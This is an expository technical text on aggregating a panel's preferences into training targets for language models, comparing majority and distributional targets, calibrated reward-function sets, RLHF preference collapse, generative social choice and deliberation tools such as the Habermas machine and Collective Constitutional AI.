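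## Should the target be the majority's position or the whole spread of opinion?

Most of the rules so far turn the panel's answers into a single ranking of outcomes, but a developer could instead keep the disagreement. Suppose 60% of a panel prefers a carbon tax to no tax. With a majority target, the model learns to choose the tax every time, while with a distributional target it learns to choose the tax 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues used both, training their model on vote shares and scoring it against majorities.

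The choice affects both the order that a later fit recovers (Borda's from shares, Copeland's from majority labels) and whose preferences the model follows. Suppose 60% of the panel prefers one answer. With the majority target, the model always agrees with that 60% and never with the other 40%, so it agrees with a randomly drawn persona 60% of the time. With the distributional target, it agrees with members of the majority 60% of the time and members of the minority 40% of the time, which averages 52%. The majority target never does worse on this average, so keeping the spread needs another justification, such as fairness to the minority or what people will use the model for.

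### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three senses in which a model might represent many views.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question instead of picking one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. One way to find the window is to poll people, group similar answers and keep those with enough support, which requires someone to choose a threshold. A badly drawn window can give a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that language models struggle to do this.

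A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever viewpoint the user specifies, such as a culture or a political philosophy. Its developers have to decide which viewpoints to allow, and broadly defined ones can lead to stereotyped answers.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. This is useful for simulating a population or testing a survey before running it. Its designers must choose which population to match, and the model will express harmful opinions as often as that population does.

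A single model may not be able to do all three. On a question that divides people 60–40, the distributional model presents one side in each reply, while the Overton model presents both sides every time. Sorensen and colleagues point out that Overton pluralism also needs long answers. In utility control, the model answers each forced choice with one letter, which can express a majority or a distribution but not a range of views, so a developer who wants the range has to train on written answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

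### A 60% model is not a 60–40 panel

Training on soft shares captures the panel's overall split but not how preferences differ between personas. If 60 personas always choose the tax and 40 never do, the trained model has a single, weak preference for the tax, equal to a utility gap of 0.41 under Bradley and Terry's formula. A panel of 100 nearly indifferent personas, each choosing the tax 60% of the time, would produce exactly the same target.

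The difference shows up when two questions are linked. Suppose 60% of a panel supports a carbon tax and 60% supports a ban on new coal plants. Both panels below fit those shares.

| | Both policies | Tax only | Ban only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Second panel | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Model trained on the shares | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |

The last row assumes that the model answers the two questions separately, and it matches neither panel. Using the model to estimate support for the two policies as a package would give 36%, when the right answer is 60% or 20%, depending on the panel. If both questions came up in one conversation, the model could take its first answer into account when giving the second, but it could not learn how from the shares.

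The majority target has a related problem. It favours both policies, but only 20% of the personas in the second panel want both. If a third question asked whether the country should adopt both, 80% would say no, and the majority's three answers would contradict one another. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It can arise even when every persona is consistent and the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle.

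Adding a small bonus to one option can also distinguish a divided panel from an undecided model. Suppose half the panel strongly wants a high carbon tax and half strongly wants none, so the fitted utilities are equal. If the no-tax option now comes with a kayak, hardly anyone on the panel would change sides, but a model that values the two policies equally and likes kayaks would choose no tax nearly every time. The developers could train the model on the panel's actual split for this question too, but only if they thought to include it.

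### A small set of coherent reward functions

A method that keeps the camps apart comes from Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, whose four authors also worked on the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues cited in earlier sections. They replace the single reward model with a small set of reward functions, each with a weight. Every function ranks the answers consistently. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers a and b,

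$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(a) > r_j(b)\big] = p(a,b)$$

Here α_j is the weight of function r_j, the bracketed term is 1 if r_j scores a above b and 0 otherwise, and p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two sides.

The developer then trains one language model on each function. For each request, the system can pick a model at random according to the weights, pick the model closest to the user's stated preferences, or collect answers from all the models. These options correspond roughly to the three kinds of pluralism.

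In the coal example, a function that favours both policies, weighted 0.6, and one that opposes both, weighted 0.4, reproduce the shares exactly, and each would give consistent answers. But three functions copied from the second panel would reproduce the shares equally well. We can't tell from the votes which set is right, because infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same shares. Halpern and colleagues therefore look for any calibrated set rather than trying to recover the true camps.

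This limit applies to anonymous votes. A developer who puts both questions to the same personas can tell the two panels apart immediately.

How many functions does it take? For a list of m outcomes, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are always enough for perfect calibration. That is 69,379 for the 373 outcomes in the simulated assembly, and the authors prove that no efficient algorithm can find such a set unless P = NP. An approximate set is much easier. Draw k annotators at random and give each one's own reward function a weight of 1/k. On a pair with share p, the expected squared error is

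$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

Seven functions therefore keep the typical error below 20 points, and 25 keep it to 10 points, however many annotators or outcomes there are.

This argument proves only that a good set exists when the annotators are real people, because nobody observes their complete reward functions, but with personas it is close to a practical method. Dividing the simulated assembly's 76,476 votes among 25 fixed personas would give each about 3,060, or roughly 16 comparisons for every outcome on the list. Training 25 separate models would cost more than collecting the votes.

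For anonymous votes, Halpern and colleagues build the set in stages. They train the first function on the vote shares. Then, for each pair, they calculate the gap between the annotators' share and the share the current set predicts, and train another function on those gaps. They add the new function to the set, choose the weights again and repeat.

They tested the procedure on four public datasets, starting from versions of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model. Several people had judged each pair of answers in three of the datasets, and ten reward models had done so in the fourth. They compared the results with the best possible single function, which always sides with the majority. On new prompts, two to four functions together had a lower calibration error than this single function, and the gains levelled off at about six.

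The bound is easier to beat than it looks. On a pair that splits 60–40, always siding with the majority has a squared error of 0.16, while predicting an even split has an error of 0.01. A set made up of any function and its exact opposite, weighted equally, predicts an even split on every pair. Averaged over a whole dataset, the error of this trivial set minus the error of the bound equals the average majority share minus 0.75. The trivial set would therefore probably have beaten the bound on the two datasets where majorities averaged 63% and 74%, but not on the two where they averaged 76% and 84%. The result on the 84% dataset, which consists of ratings of summaries, is the most convincing evidence that the functions learned something about who disagrees over what.

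When Halpern and colleagues had the functions score 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, the functions ranked the answers differently. The published examples suggest that many of the differences were in tone and emphasis. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, the top-ranked answers from five functions were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in length and in how much they stressed spiritual value or historical evidence. No experiment has tested whether the method would recover political camps from a panel's votes on policies.

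A calibrated set could also contain a function with extreme views. A developer can provably remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration, but this guarantee is of little use for a divided panel. If the typical error must stay under 25 points, the guarantee covers only functions that disagree with people more than five times as often as the best possible function does. When majorities average less than 80%, even the best function disagrees with a random annotator more than 20% of the time, so no function can disagree five times as often, because that would exceed 100%.

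### How does optimisation turn a split into near-unanimity?

Votes and a reward model can both reflect a split of opinion that disappears when a developer trains the language model. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, so a language model trained only to maximise reward gives that answer every time, which they call preference collapse.

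Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Xiao and colleagues show that this generally doesn't preserve the split, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the formula given earlier, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. The trained model therefore matches the population in general only when β is 1 and the original model was evenly split. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, a model that originally gave the two answers equally often would give the first one 98% of the time at β = 10. A model that originally gave the first answer 10% of the time would give it only 14% of the time at β = 1.

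*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces the problem to the penalty, which does two jobs at once. It keeps the model's answers close to the original ones, and it keeps them varied. Its proposed method gives each job a separate weight. Xiao and colleagues in effect drop the first job altogether and reward variety alone:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\big] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$$

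These are exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assigns. The variant for language models is restricted to answers that resemble natural text. In tests on two open-weight models, the divergence between the trained model's probabilities and those of the reward model fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. Both models came clearly closer to the reward model but were still some way from matching it. The comparison was with the pooled reward model, so the method would inherit any error from pooling.

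Mazeika and colleagues avoided this kind of collapse by training directly on vote shares, but the split can still collapse when people use the model. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, a model that has learned a 60–40 split gives the majority's answer 69% of the time. At 0 it gives that answer every time, just like a model trained on majority labels. A distributional target therefore has to specify the temperature as well as the shares.

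A set of reward functions doesn't have this weakness. Each model in the set is supposed to choose the option its own function scores highest every time, so strong optimisation does no damage, and the weights on the models preserve the split in opinion.

### How closely do models match real opinion?

Ordinary alignment training seems to move models away from the distribution of human opinion. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions, before and after alignment training, with the answers of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The models' distance from the American answers was between 0.36 and 0.43 before alignment and between 0.41 and 0.56 after, and it increased for every model. The Japanese respondents were closer to the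 Americans than any of the models were, at a distance of 0.26.

Their explanation is that a model trained to predict text learns to give each answer about as often as it appears in the text, and that alignment training has no such tendency. One exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the aligned version came closer to people's answers. They advise caution about this result because they could not confirm which versions they were comparing.

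All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent models did no better on Jang and colleagues' reactor question. Their estimates of support ranged from 29% to 89%, while actual support was 57%.

Errors like these affect the two targets differently. If the simulation gives 89% and the truth is 57%, the majority target is still right, but the distributional target is 32 points off. If the simulation gives 29% for the same question, the majority target is on the wrong side and the distributional target is 28 points off. The majority target tolerates any error that doesn't cross 50%, which favours it on lopsided questions. On close questions, errors often cross 50% and reverse the majority target, while the distributional target is off only by the size of the error.

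Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on survey data to improve the match, but doubt that the improvement would carry over to new questions. Training on a panel's shares is a version of the same idea. Mazeika and colleagues' test probably reused the training outcomes, so it does little to settle the doubt.

### Do forced choices hide agreement?

Both targets usually start from forced choices, which record what people prefer but not what they would accept. Chua and colleagues, who let Malaysian participants accept any number of chatbot answers, argue that a forced choice can create a single winner even when people would accept several answers. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Someone might accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A forced choice would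 produce a majority for one year, and a majority label would then discard the other.

The study's participants accepted more than one of the three answers in 225 of 321 judgments. The study also compared the result of picking a single winner with the number of answers that most raters accepted.

| Answer | Prompts won as the single winner | Prompts where at least two of three raters accepted it |
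|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
| C | 14 | 73 |

Answer A looks dominant in the first column but ordinary in the second. Ties probably explain part of the difference, because 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner. Answer B received more acceptances than A overall (220 against 212) but won far fewer prompts, which suggests the tie-breaking rule tended to favour A.

A stricter measure, like the 79% figure discussed earlier, is close to what chance would produce. All three raters accepted at least two of the answers on 23 prompts, compared with about 20 expected if their ratings were independent. The study can't show how much forced choices would have distorted the result, because nobody in it made any.

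The distinction between preferring and accepting still matters for a simulated panel. Suppose 60% of personas prefer a low carbon tax to a high one. Everyone might be able to live with either, or the 40% who prefer the high tax might consider the low one a disaster. The votes would be the same in both cases, so neither the majority target nor the distributional target would differ. Also asking personas whether they could accept each outcome would distinguish the two cases.

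If nearly everyone would accept either of two outcomes, it matters little whether the model follows the majority or alternates between them. If many people find one outcome unacceptable and the other tolerable, a developer has a reason to favour the tolerable one, even if a narrow majority prefers the other. Policies leave less room for variety than chatbot answers do, because a chatbot can give different users different acceptable replies, while a country can have only one carbon tax at a time.

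### Looking for the option that divides people least

Acceptability points to a further aim, which is neither to follow the majority nor to copy the split. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several candidate answers to a prompt and choose the one with the highest value of

$$V(y) = -\frac{1}{k}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-k R(y)}\big]$$

Here R(y) is a randomly chosen user's satisfaction with answer y, and k sets how much weight dissatisfied users get. When k is close to 0, V is the average satisfaction (mean utility). As k grows, V approaches the satisfaction of the least satisfied user (maximin). The method works when the model answers and needs no retraining. In the reported results, raters disagreed less and average quality stayed about as high as before.

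On the carbon tax panel, with utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule picks the high tax when k is below about 3.4 and the low tax above that. Like mean utility, it assumes that satisfaction is comparable between people. Candidate answers rarely have multiple human ratings, so Zou and colleagues estimate disagreement by perturbing a reward model and measuring how much its scores vary. A developer with a panel could ask the personas instead.

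### Which target suits which decision?

The main argument for a single position is that a model acting on people's behalf has to be consistent. If a model matches a 60–40 split, a user who asks it the same question twice gets different answers 48% of the time. Suppose a city has an AI agent decide, at each of ten stages, whether to continue building a tram line that 60% of residents want. If it continues with a probability of 60% each time, it finishes the line 0.6% of the time and usually leaves a partly built one, which nobody wanted. Drawing one reward function at the start and keeping it throughout would remove the inconsistency, but it would leave the decision to chance, with a 60% probability of finishing the line and a 40% probability of never starting it.

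Choosing at random is hard to defend when the stakes are high and one option is worse. If 80% of a panel thinks an agent should shut down a damaged reactor, the agent would still keep it running one time in five under a distributional target. Diamond's argument for a coin toss applies to people with equal claims on something only one of them can have, not to a question about safety.

The case against copying the spread is even stronger for questions that have correct answers. If 101 people judge a factual question independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, while a model that copies their split is right only 60% of the time. Personas' errors are less independent, so their majority would be much less reliable. For such questions, the developer would do better to rely on evidence than on any vote.

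Majorities can also be wrong or oppressive. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the harm adds up for people who are often in the minority. A user with minority preferences about formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three ways. Few people are always in the majority. If 60% hold the majority view on each of ten unrelated questions, fewer than 1% hold it on all ten. This is a good argument for letting users steer the model's style, but a weaker one on policy, because a citizen who loses a vote on a carbon tax still has to live under the result, whatever their own assistant recommends.

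Copying the distribution doesn't reliably protect minorities either. If 10% of a panel would refuse to rent a home to members of an ethnic group, a model that copies the panel's distribution recommends refusal one time in ten. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the distribution to answers within a range judged reasonable. That would exclude the prejudice, but whoever defines "reasonable" would then decide much of what the panel was supposed to decide.

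A distribution is the right target when the purpose is to predict or simulate a population. If the questions depend on one another, they call for a mixture of coherent agents rather than a single model trained on the share of people who give each answer. For a user who wants to think through a contested policy, a range of reasonable views seems better than either target, since replies that match the population on average still give each user only one side. Halpern and colleagues warn against using calibrated sets on highly contested questions, where they consider a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, safer. A decision that binds everyone needs a single position, but not necessarily the majority's, since maximizing mean utility or the Nash product also produces one.

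Utility control gives a model one set of preferences for several of these uses, since the same edited model may explain a carbon tax to one user and make choices on behalf of another. For an assistant that mostly gives advice, training on shares has an advantage that doesn't depend on preserving the panel's spread of opinion. The model is nearly indifferent on a question that splits the panel 50–50, so it has little reason to push a user towards either side, whereas a 95–5 split gives it a firm preference, with a utility gap of about 2.9. Near-indifference is a weakness in an agent that acts, because something as minor as a kayak could decide a question on which half the panel has strong views. Such an agent would need a separate rule for divided questions, such as asking the people affected before it acts.

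## Can a panel write its own target instead of voting on fixed outcomes?

The rules discussed so far start from a list of outcomes that the developers wrote, and the list can change the result. Adding a nuclear war or reworded copies of one outcome to the list changed which outcome won, although no persona's preferences changed. Participants could instead describe their views in their own words. A language model would then draft statements from those views, and a voting rule would determine which drafts to keep.

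Generative social choice lets a panel write its own target. Sara Fish and several co-authors introduced it in 2023, and *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended it. The method produces a slate, a short set of statements that may contradict one another, each representing an equal share of the participants.

### How the process fills a slate

The process uses a language model for two tasks. The model predicts how a given participant would rate a given statement. It also writes a statement for a set of participants, given a number r, so that the r-th highest rating in the set is as high as possible. With r = 20, for example, it maximizes the lowest rating among the 20 participants who rate the statement highest, and the other ratings don't affect the objective.

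If there are n participants and k places on the slate, each statement should represent n/k people. Each round adds the statement that n/k participants would all rate most highly, then removes the n/k participants who like it best. The rounds continue with the remaining participants until the slate is full.

The original team proved that the slate meets a condition called balanced justified representation, provided the model does both tasks perfectly. Under this condition, each participant is assigned to one statement, with equal numbers per statement. The condition fails if at least n/k participants would all rate some other statement θ or higher, while each rates their assigned statement below θ.

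Suppose such a group existed. When the process first removed one of its members, the whole group was still waiting, so the statement they wanted was available and n/k people would have rated it at least θ. The process picks the statement with the highest minimum rating among n/k supporters, so the one it picked must also have had n/k supporters at θ or higher. The removed member was one of those supporters and so rated their own statement at least θ, which contradicts the assumption.

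On the carbon tax panel, suppose the only possible statements are endorsements of no tax (X), a low tax (Y) and a high tax (Z). Each statement on a slate of three represents 33 or 34 of the 100 personas. In the first round, the 34th-highest utility is 50 for X, 45 for Y and 100 for Z. The high tax is therefore chosen first, although it loses every pairwise majority vote. It represents 34 of the 35 personas in Group 2, who are then removed. No tax is chosen next and represents 33 personas from Group 1. The low tax is chosen last and represents the remaining personas, who are all of Group 3, seven from Group 1 and one from Group 2.

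The size of the slate matters as much as the votes. On a slate of two, a statement needs 50 supporters, and the low tax wins both rounds, so Group 2 gets nothing of its own. On a slate of one, the process follows the maximin rule and looks for the statement whose lowest rating from any participant is highest. Here that is again the low tax. Choosing the slate size k therefore means choosing how large a minority must be before it gets a statement.

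The process also needs the threshold θ to mean the same thing for every participant. Otherwise, a group that uses the top of the scale freely has an advantage over one that rarely does. Transforming everyone's ratings in the same way wouldn't change the slate, so it doesn't matter whether "excellent" counts as 5 or 50.

One might drop the threshold and require that no group of n/k people would all prefer the same other statement to the ones they are assigned. The original team showed that this is sometimes impossible. In their example, the slate has three places and six people form two trios, each with preferences that form a Condorcet cycle over a different set of three statements. One of the trios gets at most one statement, and whichever one it gets, two of its members prefer the same other statement.

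### Can a language model do both tasks?

The original team tested the predictions on 100 US residents who had written answers about abortion policy and rated five example statements on a seven-level scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o saw a participant's answers and four of the ratings, then predicted the fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 levels on average. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It still did so 83.3% of the time when both ratings were of the same statement, so it was not just recognising popular statements.

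Each prediction is in effect a persona's answer, but GPT-4o had the person's own words and ratings on the same topic, whereas the personas in the simulated assembly of Mazeika and colleagues had only a census profile and a randomly assigned party. The 86.7% figure therefore doesn't apply to personas like these.

GPT-4 had more difficulty writing statements. Those it wrote for a large, mixed group tended to be bland, probably because they were aimed at satisfying everyone. The number of people a statement was supposed to please also had little effect on what the model wrote. The team therefore used separate algorithms to find like-minded participants and had the model write for them. They collected drafts for several such groups, as well as for random and complete groups, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

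This weakens the guarantee in practice. The theorem compares the slate with every statement anyone could write, but the process can choose only among its own drafts. If the model never drafts a statement expressing a view, that view cannot be on the slate, however many participants hold it. The drafting model therefore has much of the influence that developers had when they wrote the list.

The participants' answers may also be too long for one prompt. The team proved that the model can draft from random samples instead, as long as opinions have some structure, such as varying along only a few underlying dimensions. The required sample size depends on the length of the slate and the complexity of opinion, not on the number of participants. A developer could therefore use a very large panel, although each extra persona still needs rating predictions.

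### The trial on chatbot personalisation

In November 2023, the original team surveyed 100 US residents, stratified by age, gender and race, about how far chatbots should adapt their answers to individual users. Participants read some background, considered three scenarios, answered four open questions and rated six example statements. GPT-4 and the selection process then produced five statements, each with a rule for chatbots, a short justification and an example.

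A new sample of 100 people rated the five statements, and the team assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. Ninety-three felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by their assigned statement. Four of the other seven didn't trust chatbot companies to respect users' privacy choices, and at least three doubted that chatbots can identify the truth. Each group of 20 clearly preferred its own statement to the other four, so the statements expressed different views.

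A later trial on abortion used a stricter rating scale and a comparison slate. Of 100 new participants, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for the comparison slate. The average ratings were 5.31 and 5.15 out of 6, respectively. People were assigned statements after rating them, so each person usually got one they liked, and any reasonable set of five would benefit from this. The narrow gap suggests that much of the high score comes from simply offering several statements.

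The team also looked for groups whose members would all have preferred a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five members for the new slate and nine for the comparison slate. Both slates passed because a violation requires 20 members, but the test covered only ten of the possible statements.

### Limited length and imperfect queries

Boehmer and colleagues replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, and each participant controls an equal share of the words. With 100 participants and a limit of 150 words, a group needs 34 members to get a 50-word statement, and a larger group can get a longer one. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a slate with a sentence for each misleadingly gives both views the same space. The new rule gives the majority's view nine tenths of the length.

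The new process starts at the highest approval level and looks for statements with enough supporters for their length. When it finds one, it adds the statement and removes as many supporters as that length requires. When it finds no more, it moves down a level.

The guarantee now allows for mistakes. Suppose predicted ratings can be off by up to β levels. The writing step finds statements with at least a fraction γ of the best possible support, at a level up to δ lower, and effectively searches only statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. Then no group S has grounds to object to the slate if it must satisfy both

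$$|S| \ge \frac{1}{\gamma\mu}\left\lceil\frac{c(\alpha)\,n}{B}\right\rceil \quad\text{and}\quad \text{a shortfall of more than } 2\beta+\delta \text{ levels}$$

where c(α) is the length of the statement the group wants, B is the limit on total length, and the shortfall is the gap between the threshold θ and each member's rating of their own statement. With γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, a group needs 48 members instead of 34 for the same 50 words. Group 2, with 35, would lose its protection.

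Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can improve on the term 2β + δ, so better protection has to come from a better model. The bound uses the model's largest error, not its average error. If the largest error on a six-level scale is two levels, the guarantee rules out only shortfalls of more than four levels, which is very little protection. In simulations with artificial preferences, the slates did considerably better than the worst case.

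They then ran the process on four datasets, with GPT-4o doing both tasks. Three had 80 online reviews each, two about birth control and one about an obesity drug. The fourth had comments by 41 people on improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, from Polis, a platform where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The limit was about two words per person for the drug reviews and four for the city comments. The table compares the process with the best of four alternatives on each measure. An objection is a sampled statement that a large enough group would have preferred to its own.

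| Dataset | Mean rating (1–6), new process | Mean rating, best alternative | Objections, new process | Objections, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, balanced ratings | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 10% | 17% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

Fourteen of the 16 comparisons of mean ratings were statistically significant. The other two were on the obesity drug, where one alternative came close (3.15) without seeing the reviews. An alternative with five statements of unlimited length produced slates two to three times as long, but they scored lower on every dataset, which supports letting the process divide up the space itself.

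The ratings of these slates came from a second, more expensive GPT-4o procedure, not from participants. Boehmer and colleagues designed it to differ from the one used to choose the statements, and they report that the two procedures' predictions correlated only weakly. The weak correlation makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one of the procedures predicts people's ratings poorly.

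### One statement for the whole group

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas machine, a system for finding a single statement that a group can share. Each member writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts many candidate statements. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each candidate. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the next step as a simulated election, in which the machine combines the predicted rankings using Schulze's method and returns the winner to the group. Members then write critiques, and the machine repeats the drafting and voting to produce a revised statement. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

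In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. They chose the machine's version in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The machine presented the majority's position better than the human mediators did, but the two did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. Disagreement fell in groups that used the machine but not in groups that discussed without mediation.

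Schulze's method always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. If the candidates on the carbon tax panel were the three endorsements, the machine would return the low tax, and Group 2 would have no statement of its own. A good draft could soften this, for example by proposing a low tax with a review after five years. But such a concession improves the draft's chances in the vote only if it helps the draft win more pairwise contests.

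*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas did not hold that discussion should aim at consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the machine describe areas of disagreement instead. The simulated election would then have to reward statements for describing those disagreements accurately rather than for winning agreement.

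### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's public consultation went further than either system because it ended with a retrained model. The company ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals.

The organisers selected statements largely by a Polis score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and the score is roughly the product of the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose there are two groups, and the larger contains 90% of the participants. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller agree with a statement, it scores 0.29, and 89% of all participants agree with it. A statement that 60% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller agree with scores higher, at 0.33, although only about 60% of all participants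 agree with it. The rule resembles the Nash product, except that each group has the same weight whatever its size.

The organisers removed duplicates, reworded the selected statements and combined them into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge answers during training. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. They trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions. These tests don't measure whether the participants would have agreed more with that model's answers.

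### Simulated participants

Generative social choice and the Habermas machine already predict what people would think of statements they have not seen. In some later systems, simulated participants also write or negotiate. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds an agent for each real participant. The agent receives a record of the participant's agreements and disagreements with other people's statements, then answers a new question in two or three sentences. Another model condenses the agent's answers on a topic into a short summary of the participant's views. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, on the grounds that reading and writing take participants' time even when a machine mediates.

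*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates lawmakers who each write a fixed position on a bill. A mediator model then drafts several bridging statements of up to 200 tokens (word fragments). The agents evaluate every draft, one draft becomes the round's statement, and their feedback shapes the next round. All the drafts in a round come from the same prompt and differ only by chance. Drafting for separate clusters might widen the choice, given that the original team got bland drafts for mixed groups. In an example from *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing (Full Version)* (2025), 20 agents vote on paragraphs of a shared document. Each agent's decision depends only on its stance, not on what has happened so far.

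A proportional slate can only be as varied as its participants. Jang and colleagues found that personas played by a recent model, GPT-6-sol, used only about half as many distinct combinations of answers as real respondents did. A slate built from such personas would include large groups that don't exist in the population and leave out smaller ones that do. In their simulated deliberations, opinions shifted in similar ways even when the agents could not see one another, so the shifts probably came from the simulating model rather than from the arguments.

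### Turning statements into utilities

A slate is a set of written statements, but utility control needs a score for each of perhaps 373 outcomes, or a preference between each pair. Someone has to work out what each statement implies for each outcome, then decide what to do when statements conflict. A language model could do the first step, but the second is the aggregation problem again, with statements in place of voters.

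Suppose each statement on the carbon tax slate implies the utilities of the group that mainly supports it, and is weighted by the number of personas assigned to it (33 or 34).

| How statements become scores | Aggregation rule | Collective order |
|---|---|---|
| Average the utilities the statements imply | Mean utility | Z, Y, X |
| Rate each outcome from 0 for a statement's least favoured to 1 for its most favoured, then average | Range normalisation | Y, X, Z |
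| Count the statements that favour each side of a pair | Pairwise shares, so Borda or Copeland | Y, X, Z |
| Score each outcome by the statement it suits least | Maximin | Y, Z, X |

The rules gave these same orders on the original panel. The proportional slate guaranteed Group 2 a statement, but counting statements still puts the high tax last, just as counting personas did. Proportionality protects a group's place on the slate but does not affect how a later step weighs the statements.

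The judge's rating scale could change the target without anyone noticing. If a developer asks how well an outcome fits a statement, from 0 to 1, the judge will probably rate the best fit near 1 and the worst near 0, however strong the feeling behind the statement. The target then moves from the high tax to the low one. Asking the judge to estimate how much each group would gain might preserve intensity, but short statements contain little information about it, and a strongly worded draft may reflect the model's style more than the feelings of the draft's supporters.

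The statements can also serve as a constitution. In Anthropic's original version of this training method, a model compares two answers using one principle drawn at random for each comparison. Over many draws, the share of choices for an answer equals the share of principles that favour it, and a reward model fitted to those choices ranks answers by Borda's rule with principles as voters. An ordinary constitution that contains the same principle in two wordings gives it two votes, but a repeated statement does no harm on a proportional slate because each copy represents different people.

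A developer could also give the judge all the statements at once and ask which outcome is better overall. The judge would then resolve conflicts between statements by a rule that nobody had stated or could easily check. Halpern and colleagues make a related point about constitutions, which are produced by aggregating principles but still require discretion when those principles conflict.

A single consensus statement avoids conflicts between statements only because the selection rule has already resolved them. It also leaves more comparisons undecided. A 50-word statement on carbon taxes doesn't settle whether a fall in global poverty is better than the chooser getting a kayak. On such pairs, the judge has to use its own preferences, which utility control was supposed to replace. The developer could let the judge abstain and train only on the pairs it decides, or run the process once per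 topic. But separate topics put people into different groups, and the slates don't record who supported both a carbon tax and a ban on coal plants. There would still be no statement to settle comparisons between topics.

The developers could instead add each statement to the list of outcomes as a policy that a government might adopt. This removes the need for a judge but provides very little ranking. The statements in the slate represent equal numbers of people, so none ranks above another, and the process doesn't rank the drafts it rejected. The developers would have to put the statements to a pairwise vote. That would again be a vote on a fixed list of outcomes, though one written from participants' own words.

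If the model's job is to describe opinion, the slate doesn't need to be converted. When asked about a carbon tax, a model could present the three statements and the share of the panel behind each. But this would change how the model writes answers without changing the preferences that decide its forced choices.
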